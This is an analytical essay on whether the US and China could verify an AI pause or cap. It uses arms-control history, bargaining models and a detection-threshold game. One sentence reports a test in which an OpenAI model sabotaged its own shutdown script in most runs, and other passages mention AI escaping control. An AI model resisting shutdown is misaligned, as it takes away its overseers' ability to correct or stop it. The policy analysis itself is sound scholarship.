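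Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises when cheating is quicker or more valuable. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden ones matter more when the other side has none. By the same logic, a cap on AI set far below the dangerous level should be easier to check than one set just under it.

If A's spies and satellites can reach the minimum by themselves, the two sides don't need inspectors. Otherwise B has to give inspectors access, and what A learns may improve its prospects in a war or a race. If it improves them enough, A would do better to exploit the information than to keep rewarding B. A cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, so there is also a maximum amount of access that B can safely give. No deal will hold if what A could get by turning on B while B is open, plus what B could get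 by expelling the monitors and arming, exceeds everything there is to divide.

In the example, suppose B can safely allow enough access for A to catch half of failed attempts. Any level of monitoring between a third and a half will then support a deal. If B can safely allow only enough access for A to catch a quarter, no level of monitoring will support a deal, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

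In the model, if monitoring exposed only cheating, some level of it would always support a deal, however fast B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would discover an attempt at once and take as long to respond as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave A no worse off. This result doesn't fully apply to an AI pause, because a country that first has to restart its own program would respond later than if it had never stopped.

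A state that refuses monitoring is also not necessarily trying to hide that it is arming. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that B stays closed in their model even when everyone already knows it is arming, because secrecy protects it in a fight.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

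After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and others demanded proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That agency was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and guarding Saddam, and the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

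Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too strong, since it assumes Washington wanted to disarm Iraq more than it wanted to remove Saddam. But the case shows that a government with no forbidden weapons may have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance with the naval treaties. A factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and governments thought that only inspectors could detect the switch. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would discover how far its military stocks had fallen, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness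 of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and British officials feared that France would stop believing the promise. An AI power that had exaggerated its lead would have a similar reason to avoid inspection, and it might worry about its allies learning the truth as well as its rivals.

The interwar powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones, but they would have lost the economic value of cars and trucks. Similarly, a complete halt to AI training would mean inspectors didn't have to separate permitted runs from forbidden ones, but it would also stop harmless work.

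Among Cold War negotiations, the talks on intermediate-range missiles come closest to an experiment, because the weapons stayed much the same while the monitoring plan changed. In the first round (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from this system, but both governments now considered the security risk small, and they signed a treaty.

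Besides the change in sensor, Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985, and Soviet leaders came to believe that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Leaders who want a deal badly enough may decide that the same secrets matter less. This makes the theory hard to test, because it uses the severity of the trade-off to explain leaders' choices, and that severity depends partly on the leaders' own judgment.

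### Where AI data centers fit

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

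| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Range of uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Yes, because missile silos look different from space launch sites | Narrow | Several treaties |
| Nuclear material | No, because the same plants can supply reactors or bombs | Narrow | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes, because of their guns, armor and engines | Wide | Treaties without inspectors |
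| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | No, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it | Wide | Repeated talks but no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, in which a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The dead zone also contains drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology has produced an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no standing system for checking compliance. Technologies can move in or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed missile freeze failed after the United States asked to inspect both. The United States dropped the demand once the missiles went into silos.

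Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their evidence is weaker for AI than for weapons. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI has a lot in common with these. They were also thinking of military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code, whereas a restraint deal would mainly govern the data centers where companies train large models.

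Those data centers don't have a single position on the two scales. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a large training cluster is a physical industrial site, about as hard to hide as a shipyard. But satellite images don't show what the chips are being used for, and the same cluster may serve scientists, customers, spies and soldiers.

Whether monitoring shrinks the room for a deal therefore depends on what the deal limits. Counting a country's large data centers is somewhat like counting battleships, but checking whether a training run stayed below a limit is much closer to the dead zone. Daley notes that a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run itself. The monitor could also use this information to work out how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis, and what would slow it down.

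For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them instead of which ones they may have. A rival then needs to observe only the effects of use, but it can't respond until the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for some cyberattacks, but the approach would be little use against a decisive AI breakout.

### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides know what inspectors should look for, they may disagree about how much inspection is enough. During the nuclear test ban talks, instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960 it suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

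The next round of bargaining began with a conversation whose details were later disputed, held in New York in October 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Soviet officials later claimed that Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. An American statement in the State Department's *173. Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* insisted that the number was eight to ten but accepted that there might have been a misunderstanding. In the State Department's *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean said that Kuznetsov had asked about two or three.

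By February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would consider two or three. In July Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The envoys offered a narrower ban that needed no inspectors, and the treaty signed that year left underground testing legal.

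Daley describes both figures, seven inspections and three, as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither was derived from seismic measurements. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. Officials argued that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. But The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, observed that advances in detection had made the demand for inspections appear unwarranted.

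*The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher 2003) traces these debates from the Eisenhower administration to the Clinton administration, whose test ban task force Gallagher later ran. In Gallagher's account, what counts as "adequate" verification depends on compromises and coalitions within governments as well as between them. Physics limits what anyone can plausibly claim, but it doesn't settle whether a president should accept a 10 percent chance of missing a small test.

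Opponents of a deal can use this. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. As Daley recounts, opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater would find the right geology and hide the construction, and they treated any chance of successful cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and the consequences of getting caught. Something similar happened between 1982 and 1990, when the superpowers renegotiated how to verify two testing treaties that they had observed since 1977 without ratifying. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, concluded that the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

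Coe and Vaynman think that domestic politics is mostly a symptom of the trade-off between transparency and security, and that hawks have power because this trade-off is usually severe. If inspections exposed little, each government would accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. The inspection numbers from 1963 fit Gallagher's explanation better, because it is hard to believe that four more visits a year would have put Soviet security at risk, or that the United States would have been in danger without them. But the two sides also hadn't settled how the inspections would work, and where inspectors may go can matter more than how often they visit.

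### How the problems feed one another

Daley thinks these difficulties would reinforce each other in an AI deal. In Daley's test case, the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Fear of spying leads both to restrict what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether the other side is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires giving monitors more access, which revives the fear of spying.

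AI could speed this up. Software that helps a monitor find a hidden training run can also extract more information from harmless-looking records. A series of compliance reports might show how often a company runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitor can keep the data and study it again later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by what a rival might eventually learn from it. This is why Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

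Training methods also keep improving, so a run that complies with the limit may eventually produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Each improvement would give opponents a new and sometimes valid reason to call the old standard inadequate.

The loop is plausible, but the test ban talks only partly followed it. American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven, and the Soviet Union withdrew its offer but later returned to offering two or three. Doubt and suspicion kept the two sides from agreeing, but the gap between their numbers did not widen each year. Whether talks on an AI deal would go worse probably depends on how easily opponents could reopen the question of what monitoring is good enough.

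Preparation could make it harder to demand stricter verification later. Daley recommends that the two countries test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat. A panel that both trusted could assess the most sensitive methods and publish its conclusions without revealing how to evade detection. If both sides had already accepted a measured error rate, a senator or general who later demanded a lower one would at least have to explain what had changed.

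### Monitoring that reveals less

The obvious reply to Coe and Vaynman is to build tools that reveal only whether a rival is complying. The missile sensor came close to doing this. In August 2026 the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions hidden from Google, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, which a rival government would be unlikely to do.

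Another possibility is a neutral inspectorate that would see everything but report only whether each side was keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the trade-off entirely. But both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no spy agency had infiltrated them, and the experience of inspections in Iraq gives them reason to doubt it.

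Daley wants monitoring to have a property called filterability. The system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would measure how much information leaked when a monitor asked many questions and combined the answers with other data. Researchers have reduced leakage this way in six narrow tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work for AI data centers against a hostile state. The approach also could not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

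Leakage tests take time, which is another reason to start early, but with less revealing equipment. A very revealing device that was ready on the first day of a crisis might do harm, because a rival could see the offer to install it as an attempt to spy.

Governments could also agree to a weaker deal that requires warning of large training runs but doesn't limit them, as in Daley's test case. A country would gain less by hiding a run that it could legally carry out in the open, so the monitoring could be less demanding. Such a deal suits rivals who each fear a surprise and doubt that a short lead would last. A leader that expected its advantage to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. The warning also has to come before the owner has trained and copied the model.

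Choussat and Khoja reply more bluntly that inspectors would expose little that rivals can't already get. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. Some copying doesn't require stealing a company's files. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described strong evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American systems through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

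If inspections exposed nothing new, Coe and Vaynman's model would imply that some level of monitoring could always support a deal. But inspectors could learn things that a rival can't learn from leaked research and model outputs. Distillation, for example, copies some of what a model can do without showing which chips serve the military or where a data center is easiest to attack.

The leaks may also be uneven. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against the more secretive Soviet Union, so Washington favored inspections and Moscow resisted them. If Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American ones, Beijing might conclude that it would lose more than it gained from mutual inspection.

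Choussat and Khoja also weaken their case by treating sabotage as the fallback if either country later withdraws access. Inspectors who had spent a year inside a rival's data centers would know a good deal about how to sabotage them, and the rival would have to consider that before letting any inspectors in.

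## The view that a power should not trade away its position, even for a deal it can check

Some people in Washington and Beijing would oppose a restraint deal even if inspectors could prove that each side was complying without learning anything else. The Americans among them think a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, and that no promise from China is worth as much. The Chinese among them fear a deal would hold their country in second place. Better verification would not satisfy either group, because both object to the position a deal would leave their country in.

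### The American case

Treasury Secretary Bessent stated the American premise in April 2026: "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (quoted in The Economist, *MAD problem*, 2026). If Bessent is right, a deal that endangers the American lead risks more than it could save.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is skeptical of arms control. They expect that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies cheated. They also argue that China would benefit from slowing everyone down because it trails in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. This argument doesn't depend on cheating, since China could keep every term and still gain ground while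 America was stopped.

They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and develop American AI as quickly as possible. Some of their evidence makes denial look difficult. They describe an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips through Singapore and Chinese attempts to rent restricted chips through cloud services, and they concede that nobody polices these routes rigorously. They also cite a test where an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. They treat that result as a reason to keep the technology from spreading, but not for its developers to slow down.

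This view draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, recalls that Gray often said arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on arms limits with Britain or France, but doesn't need to because their goals are so similar to its own. It might need limits with a rival that wants to overturn the existing order, but that rival will sign only if it expects to gain an advantage. On this view, weapons are a symptom of a political quarrel, and a treaty that limits them does not resolve the quarrel. Trachtenberg would keep talking to Russia and China but would not negotiate limits with them.

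Followers of Gray also doubt that catching a violator achieves much. In the foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Keith Payne writes that American officials are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process. The institute's older example is the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German forces after the First World War. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other parties knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to enforce it, so more inspectors would not have made them act.

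Gray's saying is hard to test, because a defender can explain any successful treaty by arguing that hostility had already eased. That explanation fits the 1987 missile treaty, which Gorbachev signed, better than the 1963 test ban, which the two sides signed less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the test ban still allowed underground testing, so a follower of Gray could reply that neither side gave up much.

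The comparison with weapons is also limited, because an AI system that escaped its developer's control would threaten both sides. Even hostile governments therefore have a reason for restraint.

### Dean Ball's questions about a pause

The American policy writer Dean Ball raises a different kind of objection. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces five questions he wants advocates of a US-China pause to answer. The first is what measurable condition the two countries would have to meet before resuming development, who would decide that they had met it, and what would happen if they disagreed.

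Verification instruments can't determine when a pause should end. If a pause is supposed to last until AI is safe enough, someone has to define "safe enough", and the government that expects to gain most from restarting will tend to think AI has met the standard. Requiring both governments to agree to restart gives each a veto over the other's AI industry, but if either can restart alone, the pause lasts only until one of them wants to end it.

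Ball also asks what else the two governments would have to control. American investors could fund chip factories, data centers and laboratories in other countries, and American researchers could move there. Stopping them might require capital controls and revoked passports, which Ball points out are common in autocratic regimes. The alternative might be an agreement that covers every country able to host large data centers.

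This problem is more serious the longer the pause lasts. *MAD problem* reports that the United States and China house 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power, so a researcher who left in the first few months would find little of it elsewhere. Over ten years, other countries would have time to build data centers and a strong incentive to do so. A pause of a few months could probably work without Ball's controls, but a pause of a decade might need them.

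### The Chinese case

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. Zhao traces this partly to the "unequal treaties" China entered into in the 19th century. Chinese officials are also wary of deals that may slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status.

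A pause would preserve the gap most directly, because it stops both sides where they are. A cap seems fairer because the trailing side can catch up to the limit, but even at the limit, the country with more chips could run more copies of the permitted model and move faster if the deal broke down. If Washington kept its chip controls, China would have to stop racing under a cap while the controls continued to hold it back.

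This helps explain how Americans and Chinese can each think that the same cap favors the other. Dodge and Hochberg think the leader would stop advancing while its rival catches up. A Chinese strategist can object that the deal leaves in place China's disadvantage in the computing power behind the models.

Chinese commentators also suspect the motives behind safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". American negotiators met this suspicion in Geneva in 2024, when, according to *MAD problem*, China sent political officials who refused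 to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

Two Tsinghua University scholars make a milder version of the argument in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Neither proposes a pause or a cap. Xiao Qian wants more cooperation on safety, but warns that Washington will leave less room for it by treating every part of AI governance as a matter of containment. Sun Chenghao expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term, and would begin with less sensitive subjects.

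Beijing does not object to every limit, though. According to *MAD problem*, Chinese diplomats have floated a pause, and the government adviser Xue Lan joined a call in Washington for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a September statement by TC260, China's main standards body for AI, that self-improving AI might exceed human anticipation and control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the essay did not call for slowing down.

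Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official quoted in *MAD problem*, suggests that Chinese expressions of concern are performative. The statements alone can't show whether he is right. Beijing would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a limit that its own companies were about to reach.

### Why perfect information may not be enough

Both cases rest on fear of what a rival will do once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why that fear can prevent a deal even when neither side is hiding anything.

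In most formal models, war had resulted from uncertainty, and in the standard ones two fully informed states always settle. Powell thought this was a strange way to explain some wars. In the 1930s Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Learning more brought war closer, because British leaders concluded that he wanted more than they would ever give. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler's wish for land in the East.

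Powell's explanation is that power can shift too far and too fast. For example, suppose two states divide an income every year. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of the income. One state is weak now and expects to become strong. It would like to pay the other not to attack, but it can hand over only what it has today. It can't bind itself to keep paying once it is strong, and the other state knows this. If the coming shift in power is larger than what the two would save by not fighting, the state that is strong now does better by fighting now.

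The same arithmetic applies to an AI race, with racing in place of fighting. Suppose that everything at stake is worth 100, that the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning it all, and that the race would destroy 20 percent of its value. Racing is then worth 56 to the leader (70 percent of 80). Suppose also that a deal would let the rival catch up openly, by permitted means, until the leader had only a 40 percent chance of winning a renewed race. The rival could then expect 48 from racing and would demand at least that much to stay in the deal. The leader would keep at most 52, which is less than 56, so it races now. If the deal reduced the leader's chance only to 50 percent, the rival could demand no more than 40, and the leader could keep up to 60, which is more than it expects from racing now.

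For states that care enough about the future, the deal fails when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the fall in the leader's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the stakes that the race would destroy. The more destructive the race, the more ground a leader can afford to lose.

| Share of the stakes that a race would destroy | Fall in the leader's chance of winning that breaks the deal |
|---|---|
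| 10 percent | More than 11 percentage points |
| 20 percent | More than 25 percentage points |
| 33 percent | More than 50 percentage points |
| 50 percent | No fall is large enough |

Inspectors can stop the rival from gaining power secretly, but not from gaining it openly. They also can't show what the rival will demand in five years. By the same logic, China would refuse a deal under which it expected the United States to pull further ahead.

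Concessions can also shift power themselves. One of Powell's examples is the Golan Heights, high ground that helps whoever holds it in the next war. Fearon had shown that two states can bargain peacefully even over such territory if each small concession changes the balance of power only a little. Bargaining can break down over a mountain pass or a river, where a small piece of land changes the balance a lot. Powell found that if fighting destroys a fixed share of the stakes, bargaining breaks down only when this change is large, with the same threshold as in the table. A few thousand chips may be like ordinary territory, but reaching the point at which AI can improve itself without human help may change the balance sharply, as taking a mountain pass does.

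In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell later added a reason for doubt. The theory seems to require very large shifts in power, and a state losing ground can usually offset some of the loss by spending more on its own power. An AI leader bound by a cap could stockpile chips, for instance, which would reassure the leader but alarm the rival.

### The Manhattan Trap

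In the table's last row, the race is so destructive that avoiding a loss of position can't justify it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be at least this bad. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. They ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

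The first result is a risk of war, because if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, America's rivals would have good reason to attack its data centers before America built it. They might hold off if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing either. They might not notice the project, but anything so large would be hard to hide. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but that implies a race too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

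The next danger is losing control of the AI. Slow progress would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if a country kept control of its AI, the few people directing it would have the same advantage over that country's legislature, courts and voters as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

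But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 10 or more, no amount of trust would justify holding back. People who think winning would be wonderful and people who think it would be a catastrophe can therefore accept the same model and still disagree about whether to hold back.

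In another of their examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance of China building it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would look safer only if a deal brought its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence below 10 percent.

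The argument about concentrated power is a less convincing reason for leaders to stop. Concentrated power may be bad for the country, but the people deciding whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves. Powell describes a similar problem within states, in which a faction in office chooses a costly fight because victory would help it stay there. The argument also doesn't apply to some of the people it is meant to persuade. Dodge and Hochberg want a broad lead in AI for economic and military reasons, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

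### Compensation and narrower terms

Powell's later chapter suggests increasing what a side can credibly promise as a partial remedy. A rising state that could borrow against its future income or obtain outside aid would have more to hand over today. In an AI deal, the side that expected its position to improve could compensate the other early, in a form it couldn't take back.

A trailing side might also want compensation. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage suggests making access to next-generation chips and large cloud computing resources conditional on verified compliance with safety and security standards. Countries that complied might also get early access to some of AI's commercial benefits. Violators would face graduated penalties, with triggers set in advance. Agreeing on the triggers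 beforehand might make another Versailles less likely, because governments would have less room to argue about whether to respond.

Chips are awkward compensation, though, because they also give the recipient power. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful uses. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. Money, trade or the use of finished models would shift less power, but the timing would still be difficult. A country that received everything at the start could then abandon the deal, while one that received installments would have to trust the other side to continue them.

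Thorbecke argues that nobody should trade tariff truces or chip access for promises about shared risks. Refusing such trades would keep safety talks out of the trade war, but it would leave a trailing power with only its own fear of AI as a reason to accept a limit. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Such a threat would make having no deal worse for China, but it would also look a lot like the containment that Yuyuan Tantian warned about.

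Under narrower terms, both sides would give up less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would manage the dangers of its own systems without a binding cap. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. These arrangements would probably shift little power at first, so Powell's problem should be less severe. But parallel rules might not slow the race at all, and brakes would slow it only after someone had decided that a warning sign had appeared. That would raise Ball's question about who decides again, probably in the middle of a crisis.

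### How much a lead is worth

Fearon doubts that an AI lead would bring military dominance. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, and the attacker could not test it realistically beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, coming second might harm a nuclear power but would not leave it defenseless.

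This weakens the American case for refusing a deal, but it also weakens the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, because rivals would have less reason to start a war over a project that couldn't disarm them. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who wrongly expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon might still race or attack.

*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) also argues that the competition has no single finish line and is splitting into many domains. If so, a side that stopped in one domain could keep competing in others, and power would probably shift more slowly. Leaders in the two countries may also see the race differently. *MAD problem* says that Chinese experts tend to see AI as more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. A government that thinks this way has less reason to fear coming second, but also less reason to give up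 economic growth for a pause.

The case for refusing even a perfectly checked deal therefore needs two premises. The first is that a deal would make the leading power give up a large and lasting advantage. The second is that the race would do little enough damage for that advantage to be worth pursuing. If the first is false, the leading power can accept the loss from stopping, and verification matters a great deal. If the second is false, even a government that expects to lose ground should prefer a deal it can check. Inspectors can provide little evidence on either premise, though a serious accident might change political leaders' minds about the second.

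## How much detection makes a restraint offer credible

An offer to pause becomes credible once the country making it would expect to lose by cheating, which can happen well before detection is certain. Inspectors will never catch every secret training run, and a government that demands near-certainty could rule out deals that would have held.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a small game between two countries, a leader and a follower, to find how much detection makes a restraint offer credible. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If the monitors catch a lone cheater in time, the other country can restart its own program. The game covers a single round of decisions, so neither country can renegotiate or retaliate later.

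### The four payoffs

Gan values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy the value of both survival and control, and it becomes more likely as more countries advance.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
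|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer | 20 percent | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10 percent | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40 percent | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20 percent | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, so without monitoring both countries race and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both showed restraint. Of that 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development.

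Gan chose these numbers for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. The example can therefore show how the parts of a deal fit together, but not how much detection a real deal would need.

### Why a one-in-three chance is enough

Suppose that the rival is complying. A country that also complies gets 2.5. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 when the monitors miss it and 1.0 when they catch it in time, because the rival then restarts and both end up racing. Cheating could therefore gain it 0.7 or cost it 1.5. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

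3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5

This holds when *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Such a low figure is enough because the pause is already worth much more than the race, so a country has a lot to lose.

"In time" here means within the response window, which in this game runs from the start of the breakout and lasts 12 months. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings it would produce per month against an active cheater. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so the least monitoring that deters is

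*m* = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

For a 12-month window, this comes to 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but they still deter one because they have a 32 percent chance of noticing it within the window.

At this threshold, an attempted breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that shared Gan's payoffs would gain nothing by trying, so this doesn't mean that two pauses in three would fail. But a leader who valued control more highly, or miscalculated, could try anyway and would probably succeed. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises the required chance of detection from 32 to 50 percent.

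The required chance of detection must also apply to whatever method a cheater would choose. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish preventing violations at monitored sites from tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less compute. If monitors would catch 60 percent of violations in declared data centers but only 10 percent in hidden ones, a cheater would use a hidden one and expect a payoff of about 3.0. The deal would then fail, however good the inspections were at declared sites.

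### What both sides will pay for

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* in Gan's baseline. A country will accept this only if the pause is still worth more than a race after that cost. Before monitoring costs, the pause is worth 1.5 more than the race, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the chance of timely detection is 49 percent, so in this example any chance between 32 and 49 percent will support a deal. Both countries would choose 32 percent because extra monitoring costs money and changes nothing if neither cheats.

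A government that insisted on a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater would therefore get no deal. That would suit opponents of a deal, like those who rejected a test ban because there was any chance that cheating would succeed. A 90 percent standard would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and the two countries would pay for it only if the unit cost fell from 27 to below 8.

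### What is left to bargain over

The countries in Gan's game choose only a level of monitoring. Real negotiators would also argue over compensation, and a payment is fairly easy to add to the example. The calculations in this subsection use Gan's payoffs but are not Gan's.

Suppose one country pays the other on signing, in something like money that doesn't shift military power. The least monitoring that deters lowers the pause's value to each side by 0.86, to 1.64, which is 0.64 more than racing. The bargaining range therefore runs from a payment of 0.64 by the leader to a payment of 0.64 by the follower, and any payment in between leaves both better off than a race. The gain of 0.64 is about a sixth of the value Gan puts on strategic control.

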